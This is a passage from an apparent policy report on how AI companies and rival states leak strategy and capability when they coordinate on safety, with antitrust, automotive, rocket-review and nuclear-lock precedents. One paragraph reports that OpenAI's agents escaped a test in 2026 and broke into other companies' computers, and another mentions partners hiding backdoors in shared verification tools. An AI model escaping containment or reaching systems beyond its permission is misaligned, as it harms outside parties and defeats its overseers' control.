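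The three companies hoped to launch their authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December there was no public sign of a launch, and they had not said what powers it would have over a member that broke the rules. The Force has told developers to report incidents. Its 120-day clock started in mid-October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, and ends in February 2027.

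### What a slowdown would require companies to reveal

Supporters of pacing don't agree on what it would involve. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" or how to carry it out. The kind of slowdown matters for leakage because each kind requires companies to prove something different.

| What the companies might agree to do | What each would have to show | What a competitor could infer |
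|---|---|---|
| Train no model with more than a set amount of compute | How many chips it has and what they are doing | How large its next model will be |
| Wait before using a new model for research | When training ended and what staff use the model for | When it may release the model, and how much it relies on AI for research |
| Stop when a model crosses a capability threshold | Test results for unreleased models | How far ahead or behind it is |
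| Start the next training run no earlier than an agreed date | Its training schedule | How much time a cheat would have to overtake it |

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, proves that it is keeping to a compute limit by showing Birch that 100,000 chips will spend 90 days training one model. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run will take about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If Birch also knows that the model has 3 trillion parameters, it can use the rule of thumb for training compute to estimate that Alder is training on about 43 trillion tokens. Birch now knows when the model will be ready and how Alder has balanced its size against its data. Birch's engineers could copy that balance, so the disclosure leaks capabilities as well as strategy.

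Some of this is baseline leakage. Competitors can estimate one another's computing power from chip orders and the size of data centres. They are much less likely to know a training schedule or the test scores of a model that nobody outside the company has used.

Proof of a slowdown can also help someone break the agreement. If Birch sees that Alder has stopped two months short of finishing a model, Birch knows how long it would need to train in secret to get ahead. But Alder won't stop without similar proof from Birch. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see each other stop may avoid a race that would otherwise continue until disaster.

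Amodei proposes letting evaluators see the evidence, and calls them the key to verifying any commitment about pace. METR could inspect both companies and tell each only whether the other had kept its commitment. This would keep their schedules private, but if METR reported that Alder had broken a capability limit, the other company would still learn that Alder had reached that level of capability. Technical verification might reveal less, but it would still have to establish the same facts.

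### Anthropic slows down on its own

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Anthropic also acted without waiting for competitors. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It will also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

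A company that slows down alone runs little antitrust risk, but it still reveals a lot to its competitors. OpenAI now knows that Anthropic won't begin its next big training run before January, which Anthropic would normally keep secret. OpenAI could use the time to get ahead, or it could delay a run of its own because it has less to fear from Anthropic. Anthropic announced the delay too recently for anyone to tell which OpenAI will do.

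The delay may do Anthropic little harm. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, thinks the waiting period is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from very dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require would add roughly a year to a year and a half.

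The two figures show the gap between what a company will do alone and what it wants everyone to do. Anthropic could wait 90 days on its own, but it would risk falling behind a competitor that didn't, which is the usual argument for an agreement.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages, which are three times the harm they can prove.

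Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint contains no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies agreed in public. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, Altman's favourable reply as the acceptance, and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake.

The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's written statement that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. They say this shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent. If courts accept this argument, companies will learn not to discuss legal risks in public, even though outsiders found out about the talks through public discussion.

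The case was at the complaint stage in September, and there is no public report of a ruling since. The defendants will probably ask the judge to dismiss it. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Companies have a broad right to lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. That right should protect Amodei's requests for legislation.

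Lehane defended the talks by pointing out that airlines cooperate on safety. One of the closest precedents for the lawsuit also involves airlines. In 2015 passengers accused four large U.S. carriers of using public statements about "capacity discipline" to agree to offer fewer seats. A judge refused to dismiss the case the following year, and American Airlines and Southwest later settled for a combined $60 million without admitting wrongdoing.

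However, those passengers could point to seats that the airlines hadn't added. The plaintiffs in *Buist* sued within a week of the essay, before they could show that any model had come out late. Since then, Altman has told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and Anthropic has postponed a training run. Both developments might help the plaintiffs, but each company can say that it decided alone. The strongest evidence either way would be what the three companies said to one another in the weeks before Lehane's remarks.

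If the case survives, the plaintiffs can demand that evidence, probably including training schedules and notes from the talks. Courts often allow only the parties' outside lawyers to see such documents, because each defendant would otherwise receive its competitors' plans. A lawsuit over shared strategy could therefore put four developers' secrets in the same set of files. The possibility of having to hand over documents also gives the companies a reason to write less down, which would make it harder to find out later whether the talks were legal.

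### The antitrust bill and the 2015 cybersecurity law

Two months before the lawsuit, on 23 July, two senators and two representatives, one from each party in both chambers, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information, help one another or delay AI together in order to reduce any of six risks, which Just Security lists:

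- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing AI or using it as a weapon in a way that seriously threatens national security, including by distillation
- AI helping someone to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious dangers to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- AI improving itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
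- weak security that lets outsiders gain access to AI and creates one of these dangers, or that one of the four countries exploits

An agreement to slow self-improving AI could qualify if the companies showed that such AI threatened human oversight. Slowing development to give workers more time to adjust would not qualify, although Amodei also mentions economic disruption among the risks of AI.

A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and *only* to reduce one of these risks. That would be hard to prove, because safety measures often help a business too. If Alder and Birch both delay a model that could help make a virus, they also gain time to finish their marketing. A plaintiff could use an email about that marketing to argue that safety wasn't their only purpose.

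The bill would also limit leakage by requiring companies to have reasonable internal controls on other uses of what they receive, so Birch couldn't simply forward Alder's training schedule to its product planners. Companies that wanted to delay AI together would have to notify the Justice Department first. The department could ask a court to stop an arrangement that violated antitrust law, or one that was likely to increase the risks even though the companies meant well. The department would then also hold secret launch plans, but it doesn't compete with the companies that send them.

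The sponsors modelled the bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The federal agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats had not fully reassured companies that they could warn competitors about hackers. The act, which Congress passed in December 2015, therefore lets private companies exchange signs of an attack, or ways to defend against one, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law.

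The 2015 law is a good model for sharing jailbreaks but a poor one for coordinating a slowdown. It does not permit competitors to fix prices, boycott anyone, or exchange customer lists or information about future competitive planning, which includes a company's training schedule. The new bill would therefore protect an exchange that Congress deliberately left out of the 2015 law. The 2015 law was also temporary, and Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before extending it for a short time.

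The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has a similar gap. It protects joint research by guaranteeing that courts will weigh the research's benefits and by limiting damages to the actual harm. But Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that it excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests amending the act to allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review.

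In September Claims Journal reported that the new bill had become part of the annual defence bill, but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year. By early December there was no public sign that Congress had passed it. Unfinished bills lapse in early January, when a new Congress begins. Parekh notes that Democrats will then control both houses. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but they would have to introduce it again.

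### The argument over an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the companies' sincerity. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he questioned why they ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lehane, who said only that OpenAI needed no waiver to coordinate on safety.

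In business, a moat keeps competitors away, so the charge makes sense if the companies slow everyone down, for instance through a certificate that small developers can't afford. It makes much less sense if only the leaders slow down, since everyone else can then catch up. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would suit the leader, but Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, also welcomed the idea.

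Many antitrust experts oppose the exemption without doubting the companies' motives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them whether a coordinated slowdown should receive special protection, and its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that ordinary law is adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. One expert wrote that industries have a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can withdraw guidance that no longer works.

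A case from 1971 supports the first worry. An executive of a company that made boiler safety controls sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft an official letter suggesting that a competitor's new device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. The planned authority for AI would face the same danger if employees of Google or OpenAI helped to judge a start-up's model.

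The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, told the agencies that working together on AI can increase competition. It proposed judging an arrangement by whether it restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes competitors or suppresses innovation. Sharing jailbreak reports does none of these, but a slowdown deliberately restricts output and innovation. Arguing that a slowdown is needed for safety might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would be dangerous, but the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe.

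In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that each of the terms a pause needs to work would also help prove in court that the companies had an agreement. These terms are firm commitments, notice when a model fails a test, verification, and penalties for cheating. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, which would test every model and decide when work must stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend, and it would also keep the companies from seeing one another's results. But if one company failed a test, the others would still have to stop, so a court might treat the separate contracts as an agreement between the companies.

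Supporters of the bill reply that guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. It wouldn't stop lawsuits by state governments or by consumers like the plaintiffs in *Buist*, and a company may refuse to cooperate if winning in court takes years. Just Security also argues that the bill's burden of proof and notice requirement would make abuse very unlikely, though its authors helped develop the proposal.

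Guidance would probably be enough for sharing information about flaws and test methods, which courts are likely to permit anyway. Ferguson might support it, since he opposed withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024. A slowdown would need more than guidance, and the simplest solution would be a law requiring companies to slow down, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei's November proposal is a move toward such a law. The law would also let a regulator inspect training schedules so that competitors wouldn't have to, though the companies would then depend on the government to keep their secrets.

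*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues for structuring the talks instead, until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Trade associations already take some precautions of this kind, such as circulating a written agenda, keeping minutes, and having an antitrust lawyer in the room who can stop a discussion. Experience in the car industry suggests that such precautions matter most when meetings have a good purpose, because nobody expects those meetings to go wrong.

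### How carmakers' technical talks went wrong

American carmakers began working together on smog in 1953, as evidence grew that cars were causing much of the smog in Los Angeles. Two years later they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. This looked like a public service, since every company could use any good invention.

It also removed the reward for inventing one. If General Motors developed a better device, Ford and Chrysler could use it at once, so General Motors would gain no advantage and customers would pay more for every car. This meant all the companies were better off if nobody hurried. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution controls. It said they had agreed to install devices only on a common date and not to publicize their own advances.

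The best-known example comes from California, where exhaust controls would become compulsory once the state had approved two devices. In early 1964 the carmakers said they couldn't have controls ready before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices made by outside companies, so the 1966 models would need exhaust controls. By August the carmakers had found they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

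The case never went to trial. In October 1969 the companies accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, without admitting wrongdoing. It barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about applied research on those controls. They also had to license the shared patents to anyone without royalties and generally could not make joint statements to regulators about emission standards. The ban on exchanging applied research could also stop one company from telling another about a device that worked.

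Amodei has long wanted AI companies to compete on safety, and he says that other companies copy Anthropic's practices when job candidates cite them as a reason for joining Anthropic. The smog case suggests that free exchange can weaken the motive to compete, because a developer that must hand every safeguard to its competitors has less reason to build an expensive one. The problem is small for jailbreaks, which a developer wants to fix anyway, and larger for safeguards that slow a model down or annoy customers.

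The German case is more recent and easier to follow, because the companies admitted their part in it. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. The car stores AdBlue in a separate tank, and injecting more of it makes the exhaust cleaner but empties the tank sooner. A larger tank solves this but takes up space that could hold luggage or a better loudspeaker.

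Engineers from BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology. They had good reasons to meet, such as that drivers needed a filler that would fit any pump and that bad AdBlue could damage the system. But between 2009 and 2014 the companies also agreed on tank sizes, how far a car should go between refills, and its average AdBlue consumption. Each company then knew that the others wouldn't clean exhaust much better than the law required, so it didn't have to spend money or luggage space on doing better.

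In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or market sharing. It accepted some of the cooperation, telling the companies that they had been free to standardise the filler, discuss the quality of AdBlue and develop dosing software together.

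The economist Jorge Alé-Chilet and colleagues later estimated that the extra pollution cost society more than carmakers and their customers had gained. They also identified a second motive, which was that regulators would find it harder to single out one company if all three cut corners in the same way.

Unlike the carmakers, who agreed to be less safe than they could have been, AI developers propose to be safer. But a standard meant to raise safety can also become a limit that nobody exceeds. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, each could say that it met the industry standard, and none would have much reason to wait the 60 days or more that Amodei thinks the law should require. The planned authority could reduce this risk by setting minimum standards and letting members exceed them and advertise that they do.

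The Commission's distinction also helps decide what AI companies may discuss. A common format for incident reports and a shared method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon both resemble the filler. How long each company will test a model before releasing it resembles the size of the tank. A cautious lawyer would tell the companies not to discuss testing times, but they can't negotiate a slowdown without doing so.

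## Safety help to a rival state: rocket failure reviews and nuclear weapon locks

A rival country may use the safety help it receives to improve its weapons. In 1996 engineers from American satellite companies helped China work out why one of its rockets had crashed, and the US government accused the companies of illegally helping China with technology it also used in missiles. Three decades earlier, the United States had deliberately told the Soviet Union about a lock for nuclear weapons, apparently without giving away anything of military value.

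### The crash of Intelsat 708

On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B rocket carrying a communications satellite, Intelsat 708, tipped over as it left the launch pad at Xichang in south-western China. It flew for 22 seconds, hit a hillside and destroyed a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other estimates were as high as 100. The crash was the third failure in 38 months of a Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite.

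After paying almost $500 million in claims for Chinese launch failures, insurers refused to cover the next launch unless outsiders reviewed China's explanation of the crash. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, asked a vice president of Loral, which had built the satellite, to chair the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, its competitor Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with several retired experts.

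The investigation focused on the rocket's guidance platform, which the rocket uses to determine which way is up. The platform sits inside several pivoting frames, each turned by a motor. Because the rocket had veered three times, Chinese engineers concluded that a wire to the inner frame's motor had repeatedly broken and reconnected. But their tests had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. A sensor on another part, the follow-up frame, had also given a flat reading throughout, which they dismissed as bad data.

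The review committee met in California from 22 to 24 April, with Chinese engineers joining on the second day, and in Beijing on 30 April and 1 May. It doubted the theory that a wire had kept reconnecting. It suggested that a single break would explain the flight more simply, and that the break might not be in the inner frame. It asked China to explain the whole flight and the flat reading, and recommended a mathematical simulation followed by tests with real hardware.

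Ten days after receiving the committee's report, China stopped testing the inner frame and turned to the follow-up frame. About a month later it had traced the failure to deteriorated gold-aluminium joints in the follow-up frame's power amplifier.

The committee also gave more general advice. It called for stricter quality control, because careless handling or dirt can ruin a guidance platform. It thought China's tests of electronic equipment might be too gentle to reveal parts that would fail under the noise and vibration of a launch. It also recommended backups, so that one broken connection couldn't bring down a rocket. This advice would make satellite launches safer for people living nearby, but it would be equally useful to someone building missiles.

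### How the report reached China without a licence

Under American law, helping a foreign country with its rockets is a "defense service", and a company needs a licence from the State Department to provide it. This applies even if the helper uses only public information. An engineer can usually give a foreign colleague an encyclopedia article without a licence, but may need one to use that article to guide a discussion of the colleague's rocket, because showing the colleague which facts matter is the valuable part of the help.

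Loral had a licence to launch the satellite but none for a failure review. On 11 April, at a meeting of the committee that monitored how Loral protected controlled technology, an outside member said the State Department should see any report before China did. Those present agreed, but nobody told the review's chairman. The Loral manager who briefed the engineers on the first day in California had never prepared a briefing for a failure review. He told them that without a licence they could ask questions, request clarification, use public information, and say whether they accepted China's conclusions.

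The review's secretary faxed a draft to China on 7 May. Two days later Loral's general counsel found a copy on her desk, worried that it might need a licence, and sent it to outside lawyers. The export control manager said he told the secretary on 10 May that nothing could go out without government approval. The final version went to China by fax the same day. The Pentagon found out when one of its analysts read about the report in a trade newspaper.

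A better procedure would have stopped the fax, but a good deal had already leaked in the meetings. Despite the manager's cautious-sounding rules, the engineers could point the other side toward the right explanation by rejecting a wrong one, without describing an American guidance system.

The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the satellite affair, describes a simpler failure of redaction in a related case. In 1994 a company that later became part of Lockheed Martin wrote a 50-page assessment of a Chinese rocket motor and sent it to the Pentagon to have sensitive material removed. The Pentagon blacked out all but five pages. According to the State Department, the company had already sent ten unedited copies to its customer, a Hong Kong satellite operator partly owned by a Chinese state company. Lockheed denied breaking the law but settled in June 2000 for $13 million.

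### Whether the review helped China's missiles

Government agencies examined the 1996 review repeatedly and disagreed about how much harm it had done.

| Date | Agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | CIA | The report disclosed no significant missile technology or know-how |
| August 1996 | Defense Department | The review very likely led China to the real fault and could do moderate harm to national security |
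| March 1997 | State Department | The information could significantly improve the reliability of the Long March 3B's guidance |
| May 1997 | The Pentagon's export-control office | The help was likely to make both rockets and missiles more reliable |
| July 1998 | A team from several agencies | China may have found the fault sooner, but the main concern was that it had seen how Western engineers diagnose failures |

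The CIA considered only whether the report would help China's ballistic missile programme. The later assessments gave more weight to skills that Chinese engineers could reuse. The same Chinese organisations worked on rockets and missiles, and much of the technology overlaps. In a CIA comparison of 11 kinds of technology, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, six are the same in both, four are similar, and only the warhead is unique to missiles. Guidance is one of the four similar technologies, so its usefulness for missiles depends on the particular system.

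The House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, which reported in 1999, judged that China could adapt the Long March 3B's guidance system for the DF-31, a road-mobile nuclear missile it was developing. But the system would have needed changes to survive transport by road, and China would probably have chosen a better one if it had one. The agencies' joint team thought the system an unlikely choice for future long-range missiles. The Cox Committee also concluded that two decades of Chinese technology acquisitions had harmed American security, but that conclusion covered far more than this review, including the theft of nuclear secrets.

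The case provides better evidence of a leak changing a rival's work than any of the AI cases. Documents show what the committee told China and what China tested next. It is harder to know what China would have done without the committee. In March, before the review began, Chinese engineers had listed a break in the follow-up frame's circuit among four possible causes, then ruled it out. They might have returned to it after more tests, or only after another crash. One participant believed that without the committee China would have stuck to its original explanation.

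China's later launch record is weaker evidence. After three well-known failures, China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. It had announced 44 corrective actions, which together covered everything the committee recommended. But China would have improved its quality control anyway after destroying a village and an expensive satellite, and Loral denied that any of the announced improvements resulted from the review. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in 1998 that help connected with satellite launches had improved China's missiles "only incrementally, not by any quantum leaps and bounds", which seems about right for the 1996 review too.

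### The companies' defence and the penalties

Loral said the review was meant to satisfy insurers, and that the Chinese alone had investigated the crash. It said the committee ran no tests and only agreed that the cause was a defective solder joint, a "low-tech matter". Loral admitted that it gave China the report before consulting the State Department, which violated its own policy, but denied that its engineers had passed on any significant technology.

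The CIA's assessment supports that last point, but the claim that the committee simply agreed with China is harder to accept. A bad connection did cause the crash, but China had blamed a different one, and the committee explicitly questioned in its report whether China was looking in the right place.

Hughes had a different defence for an earlier review, carried out after a Long March rocket destroyed its Apstar-2 satellite in January 1995. The Commerce Department had approved that report before China received it, so Hughes could reasonably feel that it had asked permission. But a single licensing officer gave the approval, and the department did not consult the Pentagon or the State Department. The Pentagon later concluded that Hughes had shown China how to correct serious flaws in its calculations of the forces on a rocket in flight. The Pentagon's complaint covered months of meetings with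 Chinese engineers as well as the report.

On 9 January 2002 Loral settled for $20 million without admitting or denying the charges. It agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend at least $6 million on export controls. SpaceNews' *Justice Department Declines Further Action* reports that Loral could pay the fine over seven years without interest, at a cost of about four cents a share, and that the criminal investigation had ended.

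Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, settled for $32 million on 4 March 2003. The State Department had brought 123 charges over the 1995 and 1996 crashes and other dealings with China. The companies paid $20 million in cash and received credit for $12 million in compliance spending, $4 million of which they had already made. When it brought the charges, the department complained that Hughes and Boeing, unlike Loral, had failed to recognise how serious the violations were. In the settlement they acknowledged the seriousness of the charges and expressed regret for not obtaining licences. According to the trade newsletter WTTL, they also accepted that the government can regulate a defence service even when it involves no technical data.

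These sums don't measure military harm, since the companies would have needed a licence even if their advice had been useless to a missile designer. The affair also led Congress to move satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the State Department in 1999. A later Loral licence required separate permission for any failure investigation. This rule is sensible, but it reduces safety if the permission takes months and the rocket flies again in the meantime.

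The committee could have leaked less by reporting only to the insurers that China had not explained the whole flight. The insurers could then have refused cover until China did. China would still have learned that its explanation was inadequate, but it wouldn't have received other possible causes and a list of tests.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, where the few American guards might not have stopped a determined group from seizing one. President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons in June 1962.

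American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a missile fired by a disobedient Soviet officer would do as much damage as one fired on orders. In December 1962 the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviet Union later used locks of its own, but it had strong reasons to control its officers anyway, so it's unclear how much the American information mattered.

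In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's willingness to help a rival depends on the complexity of the safety technology as well as on politics. The early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Once Soviet engineers knew that a code could control a weapon's arming circuit, they could design a lock with their own parts. Knowing this wouldn't help them build a more powerful bomb or open an American lock.

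Later American locks were harder to explain safely. Designers buried them deep inside the warhead so that a thief couldn't simply cut around them, and some locks also disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. An engineer can't fully explain such a lock without explaining how the warhead arms and fires, and the explanation might also help someone defeat the American version. Written instructions might not be enough either, because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, learned through practice and hard to put into words. The two countries' specialists would then have to work together for some time, which would create many more opportunities for a leak.

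In the 1990s the United States refused to share the locks with China. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had begun to exchange ideas on protecting nuclear material, but these contacts collapsed after the Cox Committee's report. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials debated offering locks to Pakistan, a nuclear power but not exactly a rival. They worried about breaking the law and revealing too much about American weapons, while Pakistani officials feared that the devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their arsenal. The United States instead spent nearly $100 million on security help that did not involve the warheads themselves, such as training, fences and detection equipment.

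Cooperation with Russia went further. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions to test ways of verifying a treaty, and weapons scientists from the two countries got to know one another. By 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the American government feared poorly guarded Russian weapons at least as much as Russian strength. That year the two governments signed an agreement that let their experts exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security.

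With so few cases, it's hard to separate the effect of the locks' complexity from that of politics, since the locks became more complicated over the same decades in which the possible recipients changed. Still, hostility alone can't explain the pattern, because the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis but refused to help China in a much calmer decade.

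The same distinction applies to preventing accidental nuclear explosions. An American safety standard requires that if the ordinary explosive in a warhead goes off at a single point, for instance in a fire, the chance of a nuclear explosion larger than four pounds of TNT must be below one in a million. The United States can publish this standard, which gives any nuclear power a useful goal. But the arrangement of the explosive and the nuclear core that meets it is among the most closely guarded facts about a weapon.

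Experts can reveal a design without describing it, by commenting on someone else's plans. In the 1970s American law restricted what officials could tell France about nuclear weapons. According to Richard Ullman, who revealed the arrangement in 1989, French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance". France was an ally and the Americans meant to help, but their method closely resembled what Loral's manager allowed when he told engineers they could reject China's conclusions.

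### Which AI safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues cite the locks as a case in which the leader shared a technology because it served its own interests. They ask which kinds of AI safety research rival states could share for the same reason. They consider four risks. The first two are that cooperation advances AI capabilities, either for everyone or for the rival in particular. The third is that it exposes other national secrets. For example, two countries can't study in much detail how AI might attack a power grid without discussing the grid's weak points. The fourth is that a partner uses the cooperation to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries will use.

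They judge verification and shared protocols to be less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Why cooperation is easier or harder | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems or data centres) | Easier, because it mostly confirms what someone has already claimed | Inspectors may learn how a site is protected, or a partner may build in a way to fake compliance |
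| Protocols (agreed procedures and definitions) | Easier, because it mostly writes down what both sides know | Very detailed procedures may reveal secrets, and a country may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Harder, because the same tools can often serve capability research | A partner may misuse the computing power or tamper with the software |
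| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Harder, because good tests may include methods for getting more out of a model | Joint tests may give a partner privileged access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues define verification fairly narrowly. It includes confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, but not finding out what data the developer used. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors whose fixed resolution limits what the visitors can learn. Engineers can build similar limits into tools for checking AI, and the researchers suggest developing those tools in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a backdoor.

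The ranking is a judgement based on each area's technical features, not on an experiment. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, and they don't advise rivals to avoid the two harder areas. Differences within an area can matter more than differences between areas. A test of whether a model makes biased statements reveals little of strategic value, unlike a test of whether it can break into a military network. Software for running evaluations is much safer to share than a large cluster of chips. Thurnherr, a co-author, made a similar distinction in her advice to the British and American institutes.

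The *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that scientists from the United States, China and other countries drew up in 2025, seems more optimistic about evaluations. It lists some risk evaluations, along with verification and risk-management standards, as work in which competitors share an interest. Bucknall and colleagues also expect some evaluations to be safe to share, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. But the difference between them suggests that "evaluations" is too broad a category for deciding what to withhold.

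The rocket review is a stronger reason to doubt that verification is easy. The committee was asked to check China's explanation of the crash, which was wrong, and by saying why, the engineers helped China find the right one. Verification is therefore safest when the checker can answer yes or no, and when a "no" doesn't help the other side build anything. An inspector can safely report that a data centre has more chips than its owner declared, because the owner already knows. But if an expert points out a mistake in a developer's explanation of a failed training run, that may save the developer months of work.

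The general idea behind a safeguard is also riskier to share in AI than it was with nuclear locks. Knowing that a lock is possible doesn't help anyone build a better bomb, but the instruction to "think step by step", which is also just a general idea, made models more capable. A competent laboratory can often turn such an idea into a working method within days. Before sharing an idea with a rival, a developer should therefore ask what else the rival could do with it. A rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's files is similar to a nuclear lock in this respect, because it prevents theft and does little else. A new method of training a model to correct its own mistakes may improve safety, but it may also make the model better at almost everything.

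Safety help is easier to share in one respect for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a developer can publish a safety tool as open code. The recipient can then inspect it for hidden switches and run it without its developer's help. Pakistan could not have examined an American lock so freely, and American engineers could not have written down all their tacit knowledge. The developer must still be willing to let everyone use the tool, including people trying to get around it.

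Rivals also learn a lot from each other without any special agreement. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the largest foreign collaborator on American AI safety papers since 2017, though most of those papers had no foreign co-author. Refusing to share an idea that is already in a joint paper would protect very little. As of early 2025, the American and Chinese governments had done much less together. They had held one dedicated dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and agreed that November that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

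Reviews of AI accidents would be much more sensitive. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's agents escape from a test and break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in 2026. American engineers would have good reasons to help prevent a second escape. They could send a checklist for isolating test systems, agree on a common format for incident reports, and warn the companies whose computers were at risk. But if they studied the laboratory's records and explained which of its theories about the escape was wrong, they might also teach it how to diagnose failures in its most advanced models. The American government would need to decide in advance who could approve such help, because nobody would want to wait months for a licence after an escape.

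## Clean teams in company mergers

Competing companies that plan to merge often share information through a clean team, which passes on only approved summaries. The engineers who reviewed China's rocket crash, by contrast, dealt directly with the people who built the rocket.

Before buying a competitor, a company needs to know things such as whether the competitor's customers are likely to stay and whether its prices cover its costs. But regulators may block the merger, or the two sides may fail to agree, and then they have to compete again. A buyer that has read its competitor's contracts could undercut it on the most valuable ones. The two companies could also stop undercutting each other, which would be worse for customers.

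American law treats merging companies as competitors until the deal closes, so section 1 of the Sherman Act still applies to what they tell each other. For large mergers, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act also requires them to notify the government and wait before the buyer takes control. Taking control early is called gun-jumping.

### How a clean team works

In March 2018 staff at the FTC published advice on how merging companies should handle each other's secrets. They cited a hair transplant company whose chief executive had repeatedly exchanged information about future products, price floors and expansion plans with the head of the company it was merging with. The FTC let the merger go ahead but charged the company over the exchange, which it found had no legitimate business purpose.

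Lawyers first sort documents by who may see them. An office lease can go to everyone working on the deal, while current prices, costs and strategic plans go only to the clean team. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2011) advises companies almost never to give a competitor customer contract terms, marketing plans or detailed costs directly. The FTC staff also recommend sharing very little at first and adding detail later, when fewer bidders remain.

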